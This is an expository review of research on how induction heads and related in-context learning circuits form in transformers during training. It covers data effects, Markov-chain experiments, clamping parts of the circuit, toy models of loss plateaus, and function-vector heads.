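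The MLP could memorise sets of up to 50,000 items, five times the threshold, so it had not reached its capacity. Larger sets took longer to memorise, with the time growing roughly as $K^{0.7}$. The head's learning time is proportional to the number of pairs in the context, $N$. If the threshold is where the two times are equal, it should grow as $N^{1.43}$, and the measured exponent was 1.41. Doubling the context length therefore raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.7. The close match between the predicted and measured exponents is much stronger evidence for a race than the existence of a threshold, which both explanations predict.

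The head's learning time also depends exponentially on the initial value of $\beta$. Near the threshold, Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks that differed only in their random seed. Some learned to copy fairly early and others never did, with few in between. A single run near such a threshold is therefore very weak evidence of which outcome the data makes more likely, and this is a reason for caution about every experiment with one run per condition, including the smeared-key comparison.

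The race also suggests why skewed frequencies allow both abilities. With an exponent of 1 or less, rare items make up most of the remaining loss and the MLP never finishes memorising them, so $r$ stays above zero and the head eventually forms. Copying can also fade later if training penalises large weights more heavily in the attention head than in the MLP. The MLP then goes on memorising slowly until the head no longer reduces the loss enough to offset its penalty.

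In random sequences, the final item's label is slightly more likely to be the more common label in the context, and this bias pushes $w$ in the right direction. When Nguyen and Reddy gave every sequence exactly 50 labels of each kind, many more runs failed to learn to copy.

### Markov chains and a simpler solution

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) generated each sequence from a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. They drew new probabilities for every sequence, so the model could not memorise them and had to estimate them from the context.

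Take the sequence 1 2 0 1 1 2 1 1 1 2, a shorter variant of an example in the blog post by Edelman and colleagues. To predict the next token, a model could give 0, 1 and 2 a probability of one third each. It could also count single tokens and give 1 a probability of 60%, because six of the ten tokens are 1s. Or it could count pairs. The current token is 2, and the earlier 2s were followed once by 0 and once by 1, so the model would give 0 and 1 a probability of one half each. An induction head can count pairs by attending equally to every token that followed an earlier 2, and Edelman and colleagues call such a head a statistical induction head. The best possible predictor also accounts for how little evidence two earlier cases provide.

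Single-token counting ignores the current token, but it often achieves much of the possible reduction in loss. Suppose A follows A with probability 0.9 and follows B with probability 0.4. In the long run, 80% of the tokens are A, so single-token counting always gives A a probability of 0.8, which is too low after A and much too high after B. The table gives its average loss in nats on a long sequence for this chain and two others.

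| Chain | A after A | A after B | Equal guess | Single-token counts | Pair counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.395 |
| Balanced | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Memoryless | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In the skewed chain, counting single tokens gives about 65% of the improvement that counting pairs does. In the balanced chain, A and B are equally common, so counting single tokens gives no improvement. In the memoryless chain, the current token has no influence on the next, so counting pairs gives no improvement over counting single tokens.

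Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only models on random Markov chains with two or three possible tokens and tracked which strategy the models' predictions most resembled. The models started by guessing all tokens equally, moved quickly to single-token counts, stayed there for a long time, and then switched abruptly to pair counts. At the switch, the attention patterns became those of an induction circuit. Models from all ten random seeds went through the same stages, though the length of the plateau varied. One-layer models never got past single-token counts, even with eight times as much training.

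To test whether the plateau is a useful step towards the circuit or a distraction from it, Edelman and colleagues trained some models only on balanced chains, where single-token counts are useless. These models skipped the plateau and formed induction heads that also worked on ordinary chains. Other models trained on the same balanced sequences plus memoryless ones, which made up a quarter of their training data. They needed more balanced sequences to learn pair counting, but ended with a slightly lower loss.

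The second comparison is more convincing, because removing the single-token signal, as the first comparison does, also makes pair counting more valuable. In the table, moving from single-token to pair counts gains 0.105 nats in the skewed chain and 0.368 in the balanced one. Adding memoryless sequences avoids this problem, since both groups train on the same balanced sequences. But the experiment still shows only that data which rewards the simpler solution delays the circuit, not that the delay comes from the model having learned that solution.

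Edelman and colleagues also analysed a simplified model in which, as in Reddy's account, the second layer has to start learning before the first layer gets any useful signal. When the training data mixes balanced and memoryless chains, nearly all of the signal that starts the second layer learning comes from the memoryless ones. The memoryless chains can therefore help to start the circuit in the simplified model, although they delay it in the real one.

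When the next token depended on the previous two, models with three heads per layer first counted single tokens, then plateaued at counting pairs before they learned to count triples.

### Three ways data can hold the circuit back

Training data can impede the formation of an induction circuit if copying does not lower the loss, if the model can memorise the answers, or if a simpler use of the context lowers the loss. These obstacles differ in how much loss they leave for an induction circuit to remove.

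Without repetition, the circuit provides almost no benefit, even with longer training. Reddy used a two-layer network to confirm the effect of burstiness that Chan and colleagues had found in a larger model. From 2024 onwards, researchers have tested this effect in language data by adding and removing repetition.

Memorisation is a different kind of obstacle. Copying would work, but by memorising, the model has already removed the loss that would have trained it to copy. This can prevent the circuit from forming at all, and near the threshold the outcome depends on the random seed. Reddy proposed a race between memorisation and the circuit as an explanation, and Nguyen and Reddy confirmed its quantitative predictions in a one-layer model. The Markov chain experiments don't test this obstacle because they assume unlimited data, as *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points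 out.

A simpler partial solution leaves some loss that the circuit can reduce, and in the Markov chain experiments the model always formed the circuit eventually. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, 2024) proves that training a two-layer transformer on a more general version of the task leads to a generalised induction head. This supports the claim that the circuit eventually forms, but not the claim that simpler solutions delay it. The main evidence for delay is still the experiment with memoryless chains.

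In Reddy's task, a partial solution helped the circuit form, probably because guessing a label from the context trains the classifier, which the finished circuit also uses. Single-token counting instead spreads the second layer's attention over every earlier token, which the model has to undo before it can match anything. Whether a simpler solution helps or hinders probably depends on how much of it the circuit can reuse. Even within one task, a single setting can affect the parts of the circuit differently. Later experiments that clamped some of those parts showed that the number of classes and the number of labels delay different parts.

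## 2023 to 2025: holding parts of the circuit fixed during training

Changing the training data affects several parts of the induction circuit at once, so it rarely shows which part was delaying the others. A more direct method is to hold one part of the network fixed during training and observe how the rest learns.

To study the induction head, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) left most of a two-layer transformer at its random starting values and trained only three weight matrices in *Birth of a Transformer*. These were the first layer's key matrix, which controls attention to the previous token, the second layer's key matrix, which controls matching, and the second layer's output matrix, which controls copying. The training sequences followed general statistics about which token follows which, but also contained a few pairings that held only within one sequence and that the model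 could predict only by induction. Training the three matrices was enough for the model to learn induction.

In some runs, they also froze one or two of the three matrices for the first 300 steps. The model had to learn the output matrix before the key matrices, and learning was easier when the second layer's keys came before the first layer's. This order matches Reddy's account of nested steps, in which the model learns to copy first and to attend to the previous token last.

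In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) mostly supplied finished parts of the circuit from the first step of training, whereas freezing a matrix at random values withholds a part. They call this clamping, and took the idea from optogenetics, a neuroscience technique that uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off.

### A task that only copying can solve

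The model has two attention layers with eight heads each, no MLPs, and vectors of 64 numbers. The task uses 50 of the Omniglot characters, with one drawing of each, and five possible labels. Each sequence contains two labelled characters and then repeats one of them without its label, which the model must predict. For example, the answer for the sequence A 0 B 1 A is 0.

Every sequence assigns its labels at random, so the model cannot memorise which label belongs to which character. This removes the competition from memorisation that complicated earlier experiments with such tasks. The model also did not memorise whole sequences, although this was possible in principle because the training data contains only 78,400 different ones. The evidence is that it did well on 100 characters it had never seen and on pairs of labels that never occurred together in training.

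Guessing among five labels gives 20% accuracy. The model soon learned to choose between the two labels in the context, which gives 50%. Accuracy stayed at that level for a long time, then jumped to 99.99%. During the jump, heads in the second layer began to attend to the correct label, as measured by each head's attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one.

### Spare heads

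By the end of training, all eight heads in the second layer behaved at least somewhat like induction heads. Removing any one of them from the finished network made almost no difference, except for Head 3, the strongest, and accuracy was still about 98% without it. Accuracy was also about 98% when the other seven were removed and only Head 3 remained. A researcher who only removed heads one at a time could easily conclude that every head contributed little.

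The first layer also had redundant heads. Three of its heads were previous-token heads, and some of them supplied more than one induction head. The other five helped with copying. When Singh and colleagues removed those five but held the second layer's attention patterns fixed, accuracy fell to 34%. Removing the three previous-token heads in the same way left it at 99.85%. This network's circuit therefore differed slightly from the textbook one, in which the induction head takes its values directly from the attended token.

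To find out whether the spare heads matter during training, Singh and colleagues trained the network eight times from the same starting weights, each time with only one second-layer head active throughout. Every run reached nearly the same final performance as the full network, but the phase change came later, and how much later depended on the head. The network learned fastest with Head 3 alone, which may be why Head 3 became the strongest in the full network. It learned almost as fast with Head 3 and any one other head as with all eight.

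These runs blocked seven of the eight heads. They show that no particular head is necessary and that having more heads speeds up learning. But each run kept one head that could become an induction head, so none of them tested a network that cannot form any.

### Five computations and six training runs

Singh and colleagues break the induction circuit into five computations:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
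2. That head copies the token's identity into the current position.
3. A second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right directions of the residual stream.
4. The second-layer head matches the query to the right key.
5. The second-layer head copies the attended label to the output.

They then clamped different combinations of these, keeping only Head 3 active in the second layer because this was the simplest setting that still had a phase change.

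To clamp the first computation, they fixed one first-layer head so that it always attended only to the previous token. The network still had to learn how to use that head's output.

Clamping all of the first layer's work required two passes through the network. In the first pass, the second layer received A A 0 B A instead of A 0 B 1 A. Each position held the token before it, except the first, which has no predecessor, and the last, which kept its own token to use as the query. The second layer computed its attention from this shifted sequence. In the second pass, it applied that attention to the original sequence, so it could still copy 0 rather than A.

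Clamping matching fixes Head 3's attention entirely on the correct label, which also makes the first layer's contribution to matching unnecessary. Clamping copying uses Head 3's attention scores for the two labels in the context directly as their output logits and gives every other label a logit of minus one billion.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | How the loss falls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 sequences |
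| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| All of layer 1's work | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 sequences |
| Copying | Layer 1's work and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 sequences |
| Layer 1's work and matching | Copying | Smoothly from the start |
| Layer 1's work and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly from the start |

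Singh and colleagues looked for parts that the network learns smoothly when the rest of the circuit is already in place, and found that copying is one. Learning still plateaus when the network has to learn the first layer's work and matching together, so these must contain at least two parts. Matching alone is learned almost smoothly, so the first layer's work is the other part. The phase change therefore involves three parts: a previous-token part (computations 1 and 2), a matching part (computation 4 and the query and key half of 3) and a copying part (computation 5 and the value half of 3).

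The evidence for the previous-token part is the least direct, since none of these runs left only that part to learn. Supplying the copying part shortened the drop from 200,000 sequences to 50,000. This was the most surprising result, because earlier explanations of the phase change had concentrated on how the two layers must cooperate to find the right token, and many researchers assumed that copying it was easy. Some of the speedup may occur because the clamp rules out the three absent labels, which starts the network at 50% accuracy.

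Fixing a perfect previous-token pattern had little effect, but doing all of the first layer's work for the network helped a lot. Besides the pattern, the second layer needs the previous token's identity in a form it can use, which smeared keys provided in 2022. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that clamping the whole first layer also makes the task easier in another way. The two passes keep the current and previous tokens separate, whereas in an ordinary network each position's vector contains both added together, and the second layer has to separate them.

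The short sequences may also explain why the pattern mattered so little. An untrained head that spreads its attention evenly already gives half of it to the previous token at the second position and a quarter at the fourth. The head can do a rough version of its job without training, so a perfect pattern adds little.

### Why learning several parts together causes a plateau

Singh and colleagues illustrate the plateau with a toy model, in which gradient descent has to learn three vectors whose product matches a target. Three ordinary numbers are enough to show the same behaviour. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the quality of the three parts, with the loss

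$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2.$$

The loss is zero when the product is 1. Following the gradient, $a$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc),$$

and $b$ and $c$ follow the same rule with the letters exchanged. The factor $bc$ causes the delay, because improving $a$ hardly helps while $b$ and $c$ are still poor.

Suppose that every number the model has to learn starts at 0.1 and that a clamped number stays at 1. The learned numbers then remain equal. If there are $k$ of them, each with value $x$, they grow at the rate $x^{k-1}(1-x^k)$, and the time to get from 0.1 to 0.5 is

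$$\int_{0.1}^{0.5} \frac{dx}{x^{k-1}(1-x^k)}.$$

| Numbers to learn | Speed at the start | Time until each reaches 0.5 | Time until the product reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.010 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| Two, with one clamped at 1 | 0.099 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| One, with two clamped at 1 | 0.900 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

With three numbers to learn, each takes about five of the 8.1 units of time to rise from 0.1 to 0.2. The loss falls only from 0.499 to 0.492 in that time, so the curve looks flat even though all three numbers have doubled. With one number to learn, progress is fastest at the start, so there is no plateau.

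Lower starting values make the differences much larger. If the numbers start at 0.01, they take 98 units of time to reach 0.5 when the model learns three together, 4.1 when it learns two and 0.68 when it learns one. If they all start at zero, they never move when the model learns two or three. Singh and colleagues prove that zero is a saddle point of their vector version, meaning that the slope there is zero although some directions lead downhill. A small step of size $\varepsilon$ in the best direction lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^3$ with three vectors and $\varepsilon^2$ with two, so the model takes longer to leave the plateau when it has more parts to learn.

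The three parts are interchangeable in the toy model, unlike in a real network. The model explains why a plateau appears when a task depends on a product of parts, but not why copying comes before matching. Reddy's formula explains this order better because it specifies what each part contributes while the others are still missing.

### Clamping and progress measures

Researchers more often study training with progress measures, which they compute at saved checkpoints of an ordinary run. To track copying, for example, they could give the network at each checkpoint a perfect attention pattern and measure the loss. Clamping the matching step also supplies a perfect pattern, but it does so from the start of training, whereas these checkpoints come from a network that trained without one.

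In the toy model, $a$ has reached about 0.2 at time 5 of the ordinary run. Setting $b$ and $c$ to 1 at that checkpoint gives a loss of 0.32, which suggests that $a$ is still far from finished. In a run with $b$ and $c$ clamped at 1 throughout, $a$ has reached 0.994 by the same time. The progress measure for $a$ shows a plateau and a jump only because low values of $b$ and $c$ slow the growth of $a$ early in the ordinary run.

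The real network behaved the same way. Copying seemed to improve suddenly according to the progress measure, but the clamped run showed that the network can learn it smoothly. The progress measure still correctly indicated that copying is quicker to learn than the rest of the circuit.

Progress measures remain useful because they need only checkpoints, not a new training run. Singh and colleagues estimate that each clamped training step takes about three times as much compute as a progress measure, though a clamped network may need far fewer steps. The bigger limitation of clamping is that an ordinary network never learns to copy with perfect matching already in place. Clamping therefore shows how quickly a part could develop with the others finished, not how it developed in practice.

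### More classes delay matching, more labels delay copying

When Singh and colleagues increased the number of character classes or labels, the phase change came later. An ordinary training run does not show why, so they repeated the comparison with two of the three parts clamped.

More classes slowed the network down when it had only matching to learn, and more labels slowed it down a great deal when it had only copying to learn. Neither change made a difference in the other case. This is intuitive, since the network has to distinguish characters to match them and labels to copy them. With only the previous-token part clamped, both changes delayed learning, and their separate effects were no longer visible.

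The clamping results held across five sets of random starting weights. Adding labels had a slightly less consistent effect in ordinary training, where networks with 15 labels sometimes learned as quickly as those with 10.

Extra labels also mattered in Reddy's experiments, where the circuit formed reliably only if some labels were absent from the context. The two results are compatible because a few absent labels give the network an easy first step, but each additional label is one more it has to learn to copy.

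Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. This is plausible but hard to infer from their task, because it uses separate sets for the items to match and the labels to copy. A word in ordinary text can play either role, so a larger vocabulary could make matching harder too. A larger vocabulary also means each token covers more characters, so texts contain fewer tokens, which changes how far back the model has to attend.

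### Supplying a part is different from blocking it

Most of these clamps, like smeared keys, make the circuit easier to form, so they most directly show which parts limit the speed of learning. A network that can't copy in the usual way might still learn another solution.

Singh and colleagues fixed the attention pattern of one second-layer head and left the other heads free. When the fixed head attended only to the correct label, the loss fell smoothly. When it split its attention evenly between the two labels, the network did not use that head and went through the usual phase change using the others. When it attended only to the wrong label, the loss again fell smoothly. The network had learned to copy both labels and then subtract the wrong one. Consistent attention to the wrong label is as informative as consistent attention to the correct one, so anyone who tries to block a circuit has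 to check for solutions like this.

Singh and colleagues first tried to provide a working first layer by reusing trained weights. They trained three networks from different random seeds, kept the first layer of each, and trained a new second layer on top. The second layer learned much faster when its starting weights came from the same seed as the reused first layer. All three first layers had working previous-token heads, but each wrote its output along different directions, and the new second layer had to learn which ones to read. For this reason, they clamped activations instead of weights in their main experiments.

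Clamping activations can also slow learning. Forcing one or several first-layer heads to attend to the previous token had little effect, but forcing all eight to do so slowed learning severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that this kept some of those heads from helping with copying, which fits their finding that five of the eight do so in the finished network. They did not test this explanation. If they had run only the eight-head experiment, they might have concluded that previous-token attention is bad for induction.

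Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer model to add neighbouring numbers in a list and give the remainder after division by 17. The task requires attention to the right positions but not induction. Multiplying the attention to those positions by 10 from the start of training shortened the loss plateau, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau much longer.

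Gopalani and Hu also froze different parts of the model at their final values from an earlier run. When they froze the attention and embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens and positions), the rest of the model learned quickly and without a plateau. Freezing the MLP hardly helped. They conclude that the attention pattern is the main bottleneck, and the experiments that directly changed attention support this. The MLP result is harder to interpret, because an MLP from an earlier run is fitted to input along particular directions. The new attention layer may have had to learn those directions first, as the second layer did in the experiment with borrowed weights.

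Supplying attention can greatly speed up learning. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a synthetic task on which a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased all of its heads towards the correct pattern, the model converged in under 1,000 steps and learned gradually instead of suddenly. Changing every head did no harm here, perhaps because a bias still lets a head attend elsewhere, or because the heads were not needed for anything else.

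### A second layer that helps or prevents induction

In one later experiment, the same kind of clamp could either help or block the circuit. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) used a similar two-layer model but increased the number of character classes from 50 to 12,800. With random labels in every sequence, the model got stuck on a long plateau.

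They then trained the first layer of a new model while holding its second layer and output weights fixed at values taken from another network. That network had trained on characters whose labels never changed, and by the end of training it no longer did induction. It had memorised each character's label, but used that knowledge only to find the right label in the context and copy it. With these weights fixed, the new model quickly learned to do induction.

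The donor network had used induction earlier in its training, so its second layer might have kept something from that period. To rule this out, the researchers trained another donor only on sequences where induction did not work, because the correct label was in the context but the matching character was not. The new model could still learn induction with second-layer weights from about 10 to 32 million sequences into this donor's training, but not with weights from earlier or later checkpoints.

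All of these weights came from a single donor run, so differences between random seeds cannot explain why only some worked. The early weights had probably not yet learned to find and copy labels, and the researchers think the late ones had become too specialised. The second half of an induction circuit can therefore develop for another purpose, as long as it stays flexible enough for a previous-token head to use. With 12,800 classes, induction emerged more easily when the data also allowed memorisation than when induction was the only solution, which suggests that different solutions do not simply compete.

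### Training only three quantities

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Tiberiu Muşat and colleagues blocked everything except the induction circuit. They could do this because they could list everything their model can learn.

The model reads $N$ pairs of items and labels, followed by a repeat of one of the items, and must produce that item's label. It has two attention layers with one head each. Each layer appends its output to the existing vector instead of summing the two, so different pieces of information never overlap. With 32 numbers per item, the model has 28,672 weights, all starting at zero.

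Muşat and colleagues prove that only 19 independent quantities describe these weights throughout training, with 3 in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output. The proof relies on symmetry. Items and labels are random vectors with no preferred direction, so rotating all the items together leaves the data statistically unchanged. The average gradient therefore cannot favour any direction, and most of the ways the weights could change cancel out. The proof assumes that every training step uses the average over all possible data, but training on random batches produced nearly the same structure.

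The three that form the induction head are $\alpha$, which makes each label attend to the item before it; $\beta$, which makes the final item attend to the label that has retrieved a matching item; and $\gamma$, which outputs the attended label. Muşat and colleagues point out that these correspond exactly to the three strengths in Reddy's formula. They also correspond to the previous-token, matching and copying parts that clamping revealed.

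Unlike most clamps, holding the other 16 quantities at zero only removes alternatives. The induction head still formed, so in this model the circuit can form without any other mechanism. The experiments with 12,800 classes found that other mechanisms can help it form, but that model had far more to learn, and some of its training data allowed it to memorise labels.

For the next step, Muşat and colleagues let only these three quantities change and assumed that all the input vectors are at right angles to each other and that the question is always about the last pair. The loss is then

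$$L = 1 - \frac{2\gamma s}{s+2N-1} + \frac{\gamma^2\,(s^2+2N-1)}{(s+2N-1)^2}, \qquad s = \exp\left(\frac{\beta e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+2N-2}\right).$$

Here $s$ is the weight of the correct label in the final item's attention, relative to a weight of 1 for each of the other $2N-1$ positions. At the start, $s$ is 1 and the model attends to everything equally. It can improve by outputting the average of the whole context, since that average includes the correct label, so $\gamma$ grows first. Growth in $\gamma$ alone can only reduce the loss from 1 to $1 - 1/(2N)$, which is 0.97 for 16 pairs.

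As in Reddy's formula, each quantity has to grow before the next one matters. Muşat and colleagues prove that, in long enough contexts, the three always pass one half in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$, the same order that Bietti and colleagues found by freezing matrices.

The time for $\gamma$ to reach one half grows in proportion to $N$, while the times for $\beta$ and $\alpha$ grow in proportion to $N^2$. According to the equations, $\gamma$ takes about $0.7N$ units of time and $\beta$ takes roughly another $N^2$. For $N = 16$ pairs, $\gamma$ takes about 11 units and $\beta$ about 256 more. For 32 pairs, $\gamma$ takes about 22 and $\beta$ about 1,000 more. Simulations of the three quantities also showed the quadratic growth.

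Matching takes so long to learn because its signal is weak. At first, the final item gives each position only about $1/(2N)$ of its attention, so any one label has little influence on the output. The untrained first layer also spreads its attention over the whole context, so each label carries little information about the item before it. Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer model avoids the second problem because its tokens already combine item and label. Its learning time grew only in proportion to $N$.

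Muşat and colleagues hypothesize that burstiness may help induction heads form by bringing matching items closer together, which shortens the context that matters.

Their equations also predict that a perfect previous-token pattern should speed up learning more in longer contexts. Making $\alpha$ very large from the start multiplies the initial growth of $\beta$ by $2N-1$, where $N$ is the number of pairs. This is a factor of 3 for two pairs, the number used in the 2024 clamping experiments, and 31 for 16 pairs. The equations assume that the first layer copies whatever it attends to, which the clamped networks still had to learn, so the real gain could be smaller. Even so, the clamp's effect may have been weak largely because the sequences were only five tokens long.

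## Early 2025: whether other in-context mechanisms start as induction heads

The clamping experiments were about what an induction head needs in order to form. In early 2025, after comparing induction heads with function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt proposed that other mechanisms may depend on induction heads forming first. If they are right, blocking induction heads during training should also prevent a model from developing abilities that involve no copying, such as answering "Cairo".

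### Function-vector heads

When a model reads "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", some heads add a function vector at the last colon, which represents something like "name the capital". If a researcher adds this vector while the model reads a prompt with no useful examples, the model often still does the task.

Yin and Steinhardt used a method from Eric Todd and colleagues to find the heads that carry such vectors. They ran the model on many prompts for one task, each with ten worked examples, and averaged each head's output. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that Greece might be paired with Beijing, and inserted one head's average output while the model read the shuffled prompt. The head's function-vector score is how much this raises the probability of the correct answer, averaged over many tasks.

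They gave every head in seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 an induction score and a function-vector score, and took the top 2% on each as the induction heads and function-vector heads. In seven of the twelve models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores are still related. In most models, function-vector heads have higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads rank about as high on the function-vector score. Function-vector heads also tend to be in slightly later layers than induction heads.

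### Removing each kind of head

To compare the two kinds, Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of 1–20% of a model's heads with their averages, which removes anything specific to the current prompt. They then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks not used to score the heads.

They first removed the heads with the highest scores. Removing function-vector heads did the most damage, but removing induction heads also did more damage than removing random ones. They then repeated the experiment while sparing any head in the top 2% on the other score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still did a lot. The gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds mattered about equally.

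The in-context score gave the opposite result. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered the score more, although the difference was smaller in larger models.

The few-shot comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads by their effect on few-shot answers, but chose induction heads by where those heads attend in random text. The tasks also offer few chances to copy, since the paper classes 32 of the 45 as abstractive, meaning that the answer is not in the prompt. I expect the gap would be smaller on a set of mostly extractive tasks.

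Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in models with 3 billion parameters, and also measured how much removing each type of head raised the loss at each position in a text. In their standard model, removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a similar amount at most positions. The harm from removing induction heads grew as the text went on, but even late in the text it was smaller than the harm from removing function-vector heads.

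The in-context score does not show this because it is a difference between two losses. If removing some heads adds 0.3 nats of loss at both the 50th and the 500th token, the score does not change. If removing other heads adds 0.05 nats at the 50th token and 0.2 at the 500th, the score falls by 0.15, although the loss rises less at both tokens. During the training of these models, few-shot performance rose while the in-context score fell, because predictions early in the text improved the most.

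The architecture also affects how much few-shot performance depends on induction heads. Kapl and colleagues trained one model that grew by copying its own layers and another that applied some of its layers twice. When they removed larger shares of the induction heads, both models lost more few-shot performance than a standard model, though function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads in all three.

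### Former induction heads

The evidence for a developmental link comes from eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and function-vector heads around step 16,000, after about 34 billion. Few-shot accuracy began to rise around when the induction heads appeared and kept rising.

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked individual heads through training. Many of the strongest function-vector heads once had induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell while their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. But some function-vector heads never had a high induction score.

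*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* calls this evidence correlational, which is fair, because Yin and Steinhardt observed ordinary training runs without changing anything in them. The pattern has at least five possible explanations:

- A head has to learn induction before it can learn to carry function vectors.
- The model reuses induction heads because they are available, but could have built function-vector heads without them.
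- Both kinds of head depend on something that develops earlier, such as previous-token heads.
- The heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall as their attention spreads over more uses.
- Some of these heads never did induction. The score measures only attention, and in the "Cairo" prompt the tokens after the earlier colons are the example answers, which is where a head might look to identify the task.

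Yin and Steinhardt lean towards the first explanation. They argue against the idea that the heads do both jobs by pointing out that few-shot accuracy still falls when they remove only function-vector heads without high induction scores. But they spared only heads in the top 2% of induction scores, and a typical function-vector head ranks just below that. Many of the heads they removed may therefore still have done some induction.

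The one-way pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks, because induction heads appear so much earlier that a head could change in the other direction only if it became an induction head late in training.

How often induction heads turn into other kinds of heads also matters. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed the heads of three models, including the one-billion-parameter Pythia. Only about a third of the heads in either the early or the final induction circuit were in both. Some of the early ones became attention sinks, heads that attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text. This does little to show that a head has to learn induction before it can become an attention sink. With this much turnover, some function-vector heads would be former induction heads by chance. A comparison with ordinary heads in the same layers would show whether more of them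 are than chance predicts, but Yin and Steinhardt traced only the top heads of each kind.

The model that grew by copying layers gives a little evidence against the idea that induction heads simply turn into function-vector heads. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers, and six of its twelve strongest function-vector heads descended from two other heads in those layers. The evidence is weak because the second pair may also have scored as induction heads for a while.

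### A strategy that follows induction without needing it

In the 2025 experiments by Singh and colleagues, a later strategy also took over heads that had done induction, and this time the researchers tested the effect of blocking induction. Their model supplied the second layer in the clamping experiment with 12,800 characters. Each character keeps its label throughout training, so the model can either copy the label from the context or use the one it has memorized.

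To find out whether the model used induction or memory, they swapped the two labels in test sequences. A model that does induction gives the swapped label, and one that relies on memory gives the usual label. Induction dominated at first. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the model could use either strategy, and the balance shifted towards memory until induction disappeared.

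In the later strategy, which Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning, the model uses memory only to choose among the labels in the context. It chose the correct label even when that label was beside the wrong character, but when the label was missing from the context, the model gave it only 0.08% of the time.

Both strategies use the same second-layer heads to find and copy a label. The change happens in the first layer, where each label's position stops attending to the character before it and attends to itself instead. When the researchers put the final checkpoint's second layer into earlier checkpoints, the model behaved almost as before, except at checkpoints from the initial plateau. A head's induction score can therefore fall because an earlier layer changed, even if the head did not. This could also have happened in the Pythia models.

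From checkpoints alone, induction would look like a necessary stage here, since the same heads go directly from one job to the other. But when Singh and colleagues prevented the first layer from attending to the previous token, induction never appeared and the later strategy developed almost as usual. They also changed training in other ways:

| Change to training | What happened to induction |
|---|---|
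| No first-layer head can attend to the previous token | It never appeared |
| The three first-layer heads that normally do so are off | It appeared slightly later and faded more slowly |
| The model first trains briefly on data that only the later strategy can solve | It appeared and then faded |
| The model trains on that data until the later strategy has formed | It never appeared |
| The context contains exactly the same drawing as the question | It appeared and persisted |

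The three first-layer heads also show how ablation differs from blocking. Removing them eliminated induction in a checkpoint where it was strong, but a model trained without them learned induction using other heads.

A toy model explains why induction comes first and then fades. Gradient descent learns four vectors, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, whose targets carry a star:

$$L = \bigl(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\bigr)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2.$$

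The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. Induction needs $a$, $b$ and $c$, while the later strategy needs $d$, $b$ and $c$. The shared vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the second layer. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$, which compete for the first layer. In the simulations, $a$ has 20 entries and $d$ has 160, so induction develops faster. But if $\mu$ is above zero, only the later strategy can bring the loss to zero, so $d$ eventually replaces $a$.

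With $\mu = 0$, induction is as good as its rival and persists. This result suggested the last experiment in the table. Induction is normally at a disadvantage because it has to match two different drawings of a character, so the experiment used the same drawing both times. This change also made induction persist in a twelve-layer model.

These results show that a mechanism can develop in former induction heads even if it doesn't depend on induction forming first. They don't show that this is true of function-vector heads. Even a one-layer model can learn the later strategy in this task, so that strategy may be much easier to learn from scratch than a function vector.

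### A task with nothing to copy

In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model on a task with 64 items and three fixed ways of assigning labels to them, much as Egypt can be paired with its capital, Cairo, or with its currency or language. Each sequence shows four items with labels from one assignment, then a fifth item whose label the model must predict. The fifth item is not among the first four, so the model cannot match and copy. It has to infer which assignment applies and recall the fifth item's label under it.

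With one attention head per layer, accuracy rose in three stages, each with a different circuit:

| Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | The final item attends to itself | The final item attends to itself |
| About 75% | The final item attends to the labels | The final item attends to itself |
| 100% | Each label attends to its own item | The final item attends to the labels |

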